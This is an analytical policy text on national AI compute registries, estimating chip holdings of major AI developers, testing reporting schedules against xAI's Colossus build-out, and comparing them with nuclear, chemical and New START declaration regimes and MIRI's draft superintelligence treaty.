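| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
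| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, probably less than half of what was running worldwide. The rest went to uses such as post and advertisement recommendations, smaller developers' models, and cloud customers' work in other fields.

A registry of chip owners would make Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, look about three times as big as it is if readers took Google's holdings for DeepMind's. Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. About half of Google's AI computing went to its cloud business. DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which averages to 46%, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

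The 50% cloud share comes from Google's finance chief, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35% and 57% figures involve a lot of guesswork. That is why the interval for DeepMind is so wide.

The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips. Anthropic's cloud providers could quickly settle the question, since they bill it for every chip it rents.

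The company using the chips can also change while the owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A registry that listed only owners would not have needed an update, even though a different company could now train models there.

### Searching for individual supercomputers

Company totals don't show whether the chips are in one place. Pilz and colleagues tried to list individual AI supercomputers, using company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and reports of AI training runs. They found about 500 dating from 2019 to early 2025. Each had to be on a single campus and, when it started running, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's best AI supercomputer at the time.

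Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list covers only 10% to 20% of the capacity that meets this definition, based on comparing their chip counts with public estimates of production and purchases. Coverage varies widely by chip. They found between 20% and 37% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had produced by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and almost none of the chips that Nvidia designed for China.

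Scaling the dataset up by a fixed factor would not correct for the missing chips, because its coverage differs by company. It contains 149,000 of Meta's H100s and 8,000 of Google's, so Meta appears to own almost 19 times as many. Public reports give totals of about 350,000 and 170,000, a ratio of about two to one. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues compare countries but not companies or chip types. They find that the United States has about 75% of the recorded performance and China 15%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a later estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement on the US share makes it more credible.

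The dataset has gaps because some companies and governments gain more from publicity than others. Chip sellers like to advertise successful projects with their customers, whereas Google had little reason to describe TPUs that it did not sell. Governments publish more than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the dominance of private owners. Large companies may announce their biggest machine and leave out the rest. Even so, Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a plausible machine.

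Dates are unreliable too. For most systems, the start date is the day someone first reported the system, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be a few weeks to a few months late.

### What compulsory reports would add

Outsiders can already estimate who the largest owners are and roughly how much compute they hold, so a mandatory registry would mainly confirm this. Exact numbers would be useful, but few decisions depend on whether Google has 4.3 million or 5.9 million H100-equivalents. The growth of the world's stock is also fairly clear from chip sales, and a national registry would cover only part of that stock.

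The most valuable new entries in a registry would be the names and holdings of the owners in "Other", at least those subject to the country's law. The next most valuable would be each cluster's location and the date it began running. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't include locations, and Pilz and colleagues missed most of the capacity they were looking for.

The registry should also ask cloud companies to name their main customers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this would replace estimates based on power and leaked memos with figures from billing records. Attributing chips to developers inside larger companies would be harder. When a DeepMind model answers a question in Google Search, the chip it runs on could count as DeepMind's or as the search business's. The law would have to specify which, or Google's entry would be no more comparable with OpenAI's than the present estimates are.

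Smugglers would not report their chips. If every lawful owner in the world reported theirs, officials could use the production balance from the previous section to estimate how many chips were missing, but a small error in the production figure would change the result greatly. An error of 5%, the size of the April correction, would have changed the estimate for the end of 2025 by a million H100-equivalents, more than three times the low estimate of what smugglers took to China.

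## How update schedules would have recorded xAI's Colossus cluster

A mandatory registry would improve on outside estimates only if its entries were recent enough to use. Colossus, the cluster xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, is a hard test because the company built it in about four months. Enough dates are public to work out when a registry would have shown each stage of the project under different rules.

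### The build, date by date

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* date each stage at xAI's two sites from satellite images, company statements and other records.

| Date | Site | Event | H100-equivalents at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | Colossus 1 | Work starts at a former Electrolux factory | 0 |
| August 11, 2024 | Colossus 1 | First chips | 25,000 |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | First full cluster | 100,000 |
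| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online | 200,000 |
| February 28, 2025 | Colossus 2 | Land clearing starts | 0 |
| July 22, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 B200s added | 276,000 |
| October 19, 2025 | Colossus 2 | First 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | Colossus 2 | Another 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | At least 220,000 more GB300s | 1,112,000 |

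The sources nearly agree on the timing of the first cluster. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says it was built in 122 days. BOND, an investment firm, dates the first job run across four data halls to August 30, 2024, three days before Epoch AI's date for the full 100,000 chips.

xAI's web page gives inconsistent dates for the doubling of Colossus to 200,000 GPUs. xAI says the doubling took 92 days after the initial 122-day build, which would put it at the end of November 2024, 214 days after groundbreaking. But the same page dates the full 200,000 to February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. The chips may have arrived in November and started running together in February, though xAI does not explain the gap. The page also gives the number of GPUs as both 200,000 and 180,000.

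Companies can also start counting construction time late. The *S-1/A*, which SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, covers xAI because SpaceX bought it in February 2026. According to the filing, the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days. By Epoch AI's dates, the cluster started running 233 days after land clearing began, so SpaceX must have started counting well into the project.

Satellite images provide a check that does not depend on the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses them to compare Colossus with its announced milestones. But Epoch AI warns that sharp images are available only occasionally, so a new building or cooling tower may have been built some time before it first appears in one.

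### Whether other companies build as fast

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, took longer to start operating. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months, while large clusters built by companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months.

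Once chips start running, however, some other companies' sites grow as fast as xAI's. According to Epoch AI, Abilene grew roughly fourfold in 239 days, from about 130,000 H100-equivalents on September 26, 2025 to 510,000 on May 23, 2026. Colossus 2 also took 239 days to quadruple. Meta's Prometheus site grew faster, from 92,000 to 410,000 in 96 days.

A registry would get less warning of a new site from xAI than from most builders, but it would have the same problem keeping up with sites that had already opened, whoever built them.

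### The same dates on five schedules

Suppose a registry had existed since the start of 2024, and xAI had always reported truthfully and on time. A yearly registry shows December 31 holdings six months later, which is faster than the EU managed in its first round. A quarterly registry shows quarter-end holdings one month later, and a monthly one shows month-end holdings on the 15th of the next month. Under the seven-day rule, the registry shows a change a week after it happens. The last schedule adds plans for the next six months to the quarterly reports, as the 2024 US proposal would have done.

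| Schedule | First 100,000 (September 2, 2024) | Doubling (February 17, 2025) | Colossus 2 opens (October 19, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | June 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | June 30, 2026 |
| Quarterly | October 31, 2024 | April 30, 2025 | January 31, 2026 |
| Monthly | October 15, 2024 | March 15, 2025 | November 15, 2025 |
| Within seven days | September 9, 2024 | February 24, 2025 | October 26, 2025 |
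| Quarterly with plans | July 31, 2024 or earlier | October 31, 2024 or earlier | July 31, 2025 or earlier |

The yearly registry would have been almost useless for overseeing training. Colossus could have supplied about 1.04 billion H100-hours, enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's, before the registry showed that the cluster existed. Under quarterly reporting, Colossus could have done 58% of one such run before its 100,000 chips appeared in the registry, compared with 42% under monthly reporting and 7% under the seven-day rule.

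The yearly entry would also have stayed at 100,000 until June 30, 2026. By then the two sites had nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the registry would have shown 7% of the true figure. If the doubling took 92 days, as xAI says, the entry would have been 200,000, or 14%.

Quarterly reports would have worked well until spring 2026. Epoch AI dates the second cluster at Colossus 2 to April 6, six days after the quarter ended, so a quarterly registry would not have shown it until July 31. Colossus 2 doubled again before then, and from mid-June through the end of July the registry would have shown one-fourth of its capacity. A monthly registry would have shown half of its capacity from June 15 to July 15.

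The seven-day rule would have left the registry at most a week out of date, but it would not have warned of construction, as reports of plans would have. The cluster was already being built on June 30, 2024, the date for which xAI would have had to report its position, so the plan would have appeared at least a month before all 100,000 chips were running. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Is Ramping AI Compute At Breakneck Speed* quotes the company's head, Elon Musk, promising around September 2024 to double the cluster "in a few months", so the next report would have included that plan. But the registry could not have confirmed that either plan had been carried out until a later report described the installed chips.

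### How long one change takes to appear

With an update interval of *T* and a reporting lag of *L*, a change that happens just before a reference date waits only for the lag. A change just after one waits for the whole interval as well. If changes are equally likely on any day, the average wait for the reference date is half the interval, so

average delay = *T*/2 + *L*, and longest delay = *T* + *L*.

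| Schedule | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, six-month lag | 12 months | 18 months |
| Quarterly, one-month lag | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Monthly, half-month lag | 1 month | 1.5 months |

The three yearly delays for Colossus average 351 days, close to what the formula predicts. But owners can choose when to switch a cluster on, and an owner that wanted to keep its clusters off the registry for as long as possible could get the longest delay every time by waiting until the day after a reference date.

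Cutting the lag by one month shortens the average delay as much as cutting the interval by two months. The agency controls much of the lag and can shorten it by checking figures automatically or marking them as provisional, without asking owners for more reports.

### How far a growing total falls behind

Even accurate figures understate a growing fleet, as the first section showed. If capacity doubles every *D* months, the share of the true total that figures *a* months old show is

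2^(−*a*/*D*).

If the true total doubled every nine months, the yearly registry would show 25% of it when its figures were 18 months old, and the quarterly one would show 73% when its figures were four months old.

Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time is for new capacity, but a registry counts the whole stock. The stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Epoch AI estimate in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At that rate it doubles every 8.7 months, which hardly changes the result.

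| What is growing | Doubling time | 18 months old | 4 months old | 1.5 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity worldwide | 9 months | 25% | 73% | 89% |
| Whole stock worldwide | 8.7 months | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| The largest single site | 7 months | 17% | 67% | 86% |
| xAI's two sites together | 5.6 months | 11% | 61% | 83% |

The third row uses Epoch AI's finding that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The last row uses the growth at xAI's sites from September 2024 to June 2026. A single owner's compute grows in jumps, so the formula gives only a rough average, as the 7% figure for June 2026 shows.

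Epoch AI sees some signs in recent sales that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the doubling time rose to 12 months, yearly figures at their oldest would still show only 35% of the total, and quarterly figures 79%.

The formula can also be used to choose a schedule. To show at least 80% of a stock that doubles every nine months, a registry must keep its figures no more than 2.9 months old. With a one-month lag, owners would have to report at least every 1.9 months, so quarterly reports would fall slightly short and monthly ones would be enough.

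A government that only wants a national total could instead adjust old figures for expected growth, but this would not work for individual owners. Nobody could have inferred from xAI's 100,000 chips in 2024 that it would have almost 14 times as much capacity in June 2026.

### How many entries are out of date

Names and addresses do not grow, but they do go out of date. Suppose each record changes at random at an average rate of *r* times a year. The chance that it is still correct after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this from one update to the next, *T* years later, gives the share of records that are correct at a typical moment:

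(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

If a record changes once every two years on average, *r* is 0.5. With no lag, 79% of records are then correct with yearly updates and 94% with quarterly ones. A lag of *L* years multiplies these shares by e^(−*rL*), which lowers them to 61% for a yearly registry with a six-month lag and 90% for a quarterly one with a one-month lag.

One change every two years is a plausible rate for Colossus 1. Between September 2024 and June 2026, its ultimate parent company changed once, when SpaceX bought xAI, and its user changed once, when Anthropic took over the whole site. Its address stayed the same.

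The user could change again quickly. Either side can end the agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). A yearly registry would first show Anthropic at Colossus 1 in June 2027, and the company might have left by then.

The number of chips changes more often. Colossus 2 had two large additions in the eight months after it opened, or about three a year. At that rate, even with no lag, a yearly record would be correct 32% of the time, compared with 70% for a quarterly record and 88% for a monthly one. This is a reason to update parts of an entry on different schedules, with frequent chip counts and prompt reports of any new owner or user.

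### Shorter intervals

Monthly reports would remove most of the delay for sites that are already open. A short form on the number, type and location of chips might take an hour, which is little work for the owner of a large cluster. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2, for example, at $35.8 billion.

The bigger burden is sorting out errors and meaningless changes. If 2% of reports contain a mistake, an owner that reports once a year has a 2% chance of making one that year, while an owner that reports monthly has a 22% chance of making at least one. Each monthly mistake would last only until the next report, so the registry wouldn't be wrong for more of the year, but the agency would have twelve times as many mistakes to find and correct.

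Frequent updates also record temporary changes. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 in September 2025 and returned to 276,000 in November. xAI was replacing some of its cooling equipment during that time, so the chips probably never left the building. A monthly registry of running chips might have recorded the fall, and an official looking for smuggling could have wasted days searching for 67,000 H100-equivalents that seemed to be missing. Recording installed and running chips separately would avoid this.

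### Reports triggered by a change

The seven-day rule was the fastest at recording chips already running, but its value depends on which event starts the seven days. Lockwood cites Nvidia's statement that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived at Colossus. A report due seven days after that delivery would have come 12 days before training began. If the seven days had started with training, the report would have come a week after training began.

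The law would need a precise definition of the event, because companies use different ones. Epoch AI notes that some call a site operational when it starts drawing power, and others when the first cluster comes online. SpaceX counts all installed chips, whether or not they are in use, and multiplies that number by their power needs. By that measure, it had 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at the two sites a week later add up to 0.83 GW.

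Requiring owners to report every delivery would be excessive. At 72 chips per rack, 110,000 GB200s fill more than 1,500 racks, or about 17 a day over 91 days. It would be better to require a report whenever an owner's capacity has risen 25% since the last one. Apart from the seven days allowed for reporting, the registry would then always show at least 80% of a growing owner's capacity. Colossus 1's growth from 25,000 to 276,000 H100-equivalents would have required at most ten such reports, none of them since July 2025. Owners should also report falls of 25% and confirm their figures every quarter.

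A short deadline also needs a penalty large enough to matter to the owner. According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, Mississippi's environmental regulator alleged that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) started work on three sites before a state stormwater permit covered them. The regulator sought a fine of about $6.1 million, less than 0.02% of the cost of Colossus 2. A company in a hurry could treat such a fine as a minor building expense.

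### Reports of plans

Of the five schedules, only the one that includes plans would have shown Colossus before it opened, but plans can be delayed. Musk promised to double the cluster in a few months, and by Epoch AI's dates the doubling took five and a half months. According to ServerNews, Musk spoke of launching 1 GW at Colossus 2 when it opened in January 2026, but satellite images showed only enough cooling for 350 MW. Epoch AI's estimate did not approach 1 GW until June. A registry that accepted Musk's January figure would have overstated the site's capacity by a factor of almost three.

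The company's current plans are larger. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that SpaceXAI would end 2026 with nearly 1.44 million GPUs. According to ServerNews, about 420,000 of the new GPUs will go to two Mississippi sites that Musk expected to open at the end of November and in December. Those 420,000 GPUs equal about 1.06 million H100s on Epoch AI's conversion. If both sites opened a few months late, a registry that counted them as complete at the end of the year would overstate capacity by almost as much as Colossus 2 had in June.

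The registry should therefore list plans separately, with an expected date for each, and require the owner to confirm, postpone or cancel each one in the next report. Officials could then use the record of missed dates to judge later plans, for example by allowing for a three-month delay if an owner's projects had usually opened that late.

Reporting plans six months ahead would cover all the construction at Colossus 1 but less than half of a 15-month project. Officials can get earlier notice of slower projects from building permits and satellite images. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished. On that assumption, seeing a finished roof would give officials almost five months' warning even if the owner reported nothing, but not when the site is an old factory that already has a roof, as at Colossus 1.

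### Separate schedules for large and small owners

The agency could get most of the benefit of monthly reports by requiring them only from large owners. Suppose that in the energy-survey section's country with 1,440 owners, the 40 largest still hold 90% of capacity and every owner's fleet doubles every nine months. The table gives the share of total capacity that the registry would show when all its figures were at their oldest.

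| Who reports, and how often | Reports a year | Lowest share shown |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone yearly | 1,440 | 25% |
| 40 large owners monthly, the rest yearly | 1,880 | 83% |
| Everyone quarterly | 5,760 | 73% |
| Everyone monthly | 17,280 | 89% |

The mixed schedule works better than having every owner report quarterly, and it needs only a third as many filings. Having all the small owners report monthly would add 15,400 filings and gain six percentage points.

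If the agency classified owners by their size at the last yearly census, it could easily have missed xAI's move into the large group, because xAI filled an empty factory with 100,000 chips in little more than four months. Any company that crosses the size limit, or signs a contract that will take it across, should have to report within seven days and monthly after that.

Small owners' entries would still be old. If the owner or user of a small site changes every two years on average, about four in ten of those entries would be wrong at any given time. The 30-day reports of purchases and sales suggested in the energy-survey section would correct most of these errors if the reports also covered new leases. Few owners would have to file more than one extra report a year.

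## Declarations and inspections under arms control treaties

Governments that sign arms control treaties must agree how often to tell each other what they hold. Nuclear inspectors have the clearest method, which is based on how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. Regulators can use the same reasoning to set the update interval for a compute registry, although differences between chips and uranium limit how well it applies.

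### National accounts of nuclear material

The IAEA gets its information from governments, which collect it from companies. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model agreement for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Under it, each government keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. The government divides its facilities into "material balance areas" and records all material that enters or leaves each one.

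The government must report changes in its nuclear material to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Shipments on March 1 and March 31 must both be reported by April 30, so the government has 60 days to report the first and 30 to report the second. Facilities also take physical inventories, and the government must report each result within 30 days. The difference between the recorded and counted amounts is called "material unaccounted for". A government that suspects a large loss must report it without delay.

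National laws require companies to report the information that countries need for their treaty declarations. The US nuclear regulator's rule *Accounting reports* requires companies to report inventory changes and physical inventories for each area. Compute registries could work the same way, with each country running its own registry and sending the entries to an international body. A government can fine an owner that doesn't report, but an international body usually can't.

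The government making the declarations may itself be cheating, so the IAEA takes its own measurements. But measuring declared material does not reveal undeclared material. After undeclared material and sites were discovered in some countries, the agency sought broader powers in the 1990s, and in 1997 it adopted a model "additional protocol" that grants them. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded only that declared material was still in peaceful use in 45 countries without such a protocol.

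### How quickly inspectors aim to notice a theft

A state that secretly removed plutonium from a declared site would still need time to make weapon parts from it. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates this conversion time for each form of material, and the 2001 edition gives the matching detection goals.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
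| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The goals for detecting such a loss determine how often inspectors visit, whereas governments report changes in their stocks every month, whatever the material.

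Every IAEA detection goal is at least as long as the highest estimate of the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. A state with plutonium metal could have finished parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the IAEA aims to detect the diversion. The estimates leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon, but they also assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency partly relies on deterrence, since a government that expects discovery within a month may decide not to try.

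The IAEA's goals for detection time can be longer in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. It now plans inspections country by country, working out which steps a state would have to take to get material for a weapon and how much time inspectors would have to detect each step.

### The nuclear rule applied to training runs

If the purpose of a compute registry is to catch a forbidden training run, the equivalent of conversion time is the time from switching on a cluster to finishing the run. The longest delay before the cluster appears in the registry, plus the time officials need to act, has to be shorter than that:

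*T* + *L* + *R* < *D*,

where *T* is the update interval, *L* the reporting lag, *R* the response time and *D* the length of the run.

Companies rarely publish how long their training runs take, but dividing Epoch AI's figure of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 by the number of H100s in a cluster gives an estimate for a cluster of that size.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
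|---|---|
| 28,000 | 1 year |
| 112,000 | 3 months |
| 337,000 | 1 month |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 1 week |

The first three rows of the table match the IAEA's three timeliness goals, so a registry could set its update schedule by cluster size, just as the IAEA sets its inspection schedule by type of nuclear material.

On 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 102 days. Quarterly reports with a one-month lag can take four months to show a new cluster, so the run could be over first. Monthly reports with a half-month lag take 45 days at most. If officials then need two weeks to get a court order and send someone to the site, they could stop the run with about six weeks left. On Colossus 2, the run would be over in a week, so even a report due seven days after the cluster started would come too late.

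A company with a site like Colossus 2 would probably train a model larger than Grok 4. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. A run using five times Grok 4's compute would occupy the whole site for 34 days, and one using 25 times Grok 4's compute would take 171 days. Monthly reports would be too slow for the 34-day run but fast enough for the 171-day run.

The right reporting interval therefore depends on which training runs the government wants to catch. If it wants to catch only the largest runs at any given time, reports every few weeks may be enough, because companies tend to use bigger clusters for bigger models. If it wants to stop anyone from training a model that reaches a fixed level of ability, the interval has to keep shrinking as clusters grow and training methods improve.

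All of this applies only to new clusters. Taking plutonium from a store leaves less in the store, but a company that has used a cluster to run chatbots for a year can start a forbidden training run at any time without moving a chip. Reports of holdings would not reveal the run, however often the owner filed them. The owner would have to give notice of the run itself, and if the run lasts only a week, the notice has to come before it starts.

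### Declaring chemical production in advance

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires advance notice of this kind. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the deadlines for Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some industrial uses but could also go into weapons. Each government must declare the past year's activity at every covered plant within 90 days after the year ends. It must declare planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later additions at least five days before they start. For the more dangerous Schedule 1 chemicals, plans are due 90 days before the year begins, according to the organization that carries out the convention (OPCW, 2020).

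If a compute registry followed the Schedule 2 timetable, owners would report their planned clusters and training runs each year in early November. xAI started work on Colossus in April 2024, so the cluster might not have appeared in the plan due in November 2023. The five-day rule would still have required notice by August 6, five days before the first chips ran. If the rule had instead required a report within seven days after the chips first ran, xAI could have waited until August 18.

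Dishonest owners could leave a run out of their plans, but the omission would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found the run would not have to prove what the model was for.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lower declaration thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. A plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, and NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, gives 200 tonnes for most other chemical plants. Plants stay on the Schedule 2 list if they exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or expect to in the next one. Under a similar rule, a data center owner could not get off the registry by splitting its cluster just before the reference date.

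Schedule 2 plants become subject to routine inspection at ten times the declaration threshold, according to the UK government's guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). This gives inspectors a list of plants that are still too small to inspect but might grow. The same approach would work less well for compute clusters that grow as fast as Colossus. If owners had to register at 10,000 H100s and accept inspections at 100,000, Colossus would have gone from its first chips to the upper threshold in about three weeks.

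Under the convention, every plant above the lower threshold files a declaration, and inspectors visit a sample of the larger plants, choosing which ones to visit and how often. They give more weight to plants whose chemicals are more toxic, whose stocks are larger or whose equipment is easy to convert, and they time the visits unpredictably. A plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 96 hours.

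A Schedule 2 plant can have at most two routine inspections in a calendar year. If the second takes place in May, the plant's operator knows there won't be another before January unless another government requests a special one. An AI company would have time for several training runs in those seven months. The 48 hours' notice would also give it time to stop a run and delete the files, though probably not to remove 100,000 chips. Inspections on these terms would therefore be a good way to count chips but a poor way to check how they are used.

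Governments must also declare how much of each chemical they imported from and exported to every other country. If one country's exports differ from the other's recorded imports, officials know which trade to look into. Epoch AI found the discrepancy in server shipments from Malaysia to China the same way, but it had to rely on general customs records because neither country declares its trade in AI chips.

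### New START's data exchanges

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The two governments first exchanged data on their forces within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After that, each had to send updated figures within 30 days of the end of every six-month period.

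They also had to notify each other when a missile or launcher changed location or status. According to FAS, its 1991 predecessor, START I, set a five-day limit for notices of data changes. These notices kept the data current between the six-monthly reports, and the reports kept small errors from building up.

Inspectors checked the declared figures against actual missiles up to ten times a year. On arriving at a missile or submarine base, they were told how many warheads each missile there carried, then chose one missile and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared and the choice was effectively random, ten inspections would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile.

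The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the system broke down. Russia stopped allowing US inspections in 2022. On February 28, 2023, it notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notices, so it did not provide figures for its forces as of March 1. US officials had offered to keep exchanging data if Russia did, according to Fortune (2023). When Russia refused, the United States withheld its own March figures, and on June 1 it stopped sending notices too.

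Russia said it would still keep to the limits. The United States judged with high confidence that Russia did not go far above them in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one. If a country stopped declaring its chips, outside estimates of its compute would probably miss small increases too, since analysts can see a new site the size of Colossus 2 but not a few thousand extra chips in an existing building.

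New START expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Six months later, the United States and Russia were not discussing one, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

When the treaty expired, the figures from the last regular exchange of force data were 41 months old. Missile forces change slowly, so those figures were still of some use. For a stock of chips that doubles every nine months, figures of that age would show about 4% of the true total. Declarations under a compute treaty would therefore stop being useful much sooner after a similar dispute.

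Russia said it would continue one kind of notice, announcements of long-range missile launches, because a separate 1988 agreement required them, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiators of a compute treaty could likewise put the most important notices, such as those of very large training runs, in a separate agreement.

### The 2025 draft treaty on AI

Several people have drafted AI treaties modeled on arms control agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft with the most detail on chip declarations is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they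 can do so safely.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. Each member would have 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers.

| | First declaration | Regular updates | Faster reports |
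|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | 30 days after the month of entry into force | Changes each month, within 30 days | Suspected losses, without delay |
| Chemical weapons (Schedule 2) | 30 days | Yearly, within 90 days | New plans, 5 days ahead |
| New START | 45 days | Every six months, within 30 days | Each change in location or status |
| MIRI's draft | 120 days | At least every 90 days | Chip transfers, 14 days ahead |

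The technical body would also have to approve each transfer, and broken chips would count as working until it certified their destruction. The list of fields does not include the owner or the user. That makes sense in a treaty that holds governments responsible, but a country would need to add both to its own registry.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the notice threshold in the 2024 US plan. The researchers calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. Larger clusters would need proportionally less time if they worked equally efficiently. The last column of the table below gives the researchers' view of how easily governments could find each cluster.

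| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the limit | Ease of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A register that is up to 90 days old could reveal a new cluster before it finished a forbidden run only if the cluster had fewer than about 130 H100s. The draft therefore doesn't rely on the register to catch forbidden runs. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips in declared facilities, and anyone planning a run above 10^22 operations would need approval first. Inspectors would use the register to identify which buildings to inspect, and 90 days is reasonable for that if they also get two weeks' notice of every transfer.

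The larger risk is an undeclared cluster. A hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because its owner could finish a banned run in less than two weeks and the researchers don't know whether governments could find it. The smallest clusters are hard to find but slow, and the largest would be hard to hide despite their speed. The draft would let members request inspections at short notice, but only of sites that someone already suspected.

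The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first track chips at home, then periodically tell each other about the hardware behind their most important AI systems and give advance notice of major training runs. Limits would come later. On this path, national registries would be useful well before any treaty, and each government could correct its own list before a rival relied on it.

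Members could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. New START required three months' notice, but Russia never gave it because it suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing. A government could do the same with an AI treaty. The agreement also wouldn't bind countries that never joined, though MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could still deter or detect most dangerous projects elsewhere.

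### Civilian use

IAEA safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention show that governments will declare the contents of civilian industries if the declarations are limited enough. The IAEA's accounts cover uranium in ordinary power stations, and the convention's rules cover plants whose products are legal. These precedents matter for chips because almost everyone uses them for harmless work, which is the simplest objection to treating them like weapons material. New START is a poor model here because nuclear warheads have no civilian use.

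A forbidden training run leaves every chip in its place, so counting chips would not detect it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. An operator could secretly put undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor and make plutonium, and all the declared fuel would still be there. Inspectors try to detect this by monitoring how the facility operates, using cameras and seals as well as counts. The equivalent for chips would be to monitor their use, which is technically harder than counting them and much less welcome to their owners.

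Chips are easier to account for than uranium. Plants that process nuclear material in bulk can never measure it perfectly, so a small theft may look like measurement error, but inspectors can count chips exactly. Serial numbers also make it harder to borrow chips from another site for the day of an inspection, a trick that the IAEA's glossary lists for nuclear material.

### Numbers

According to MIRI's researchers, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and carried out 2,262 inspections in the year to June 2022, about three per facility. By comparison, the EU alone has more than 2,000 data centers, and chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

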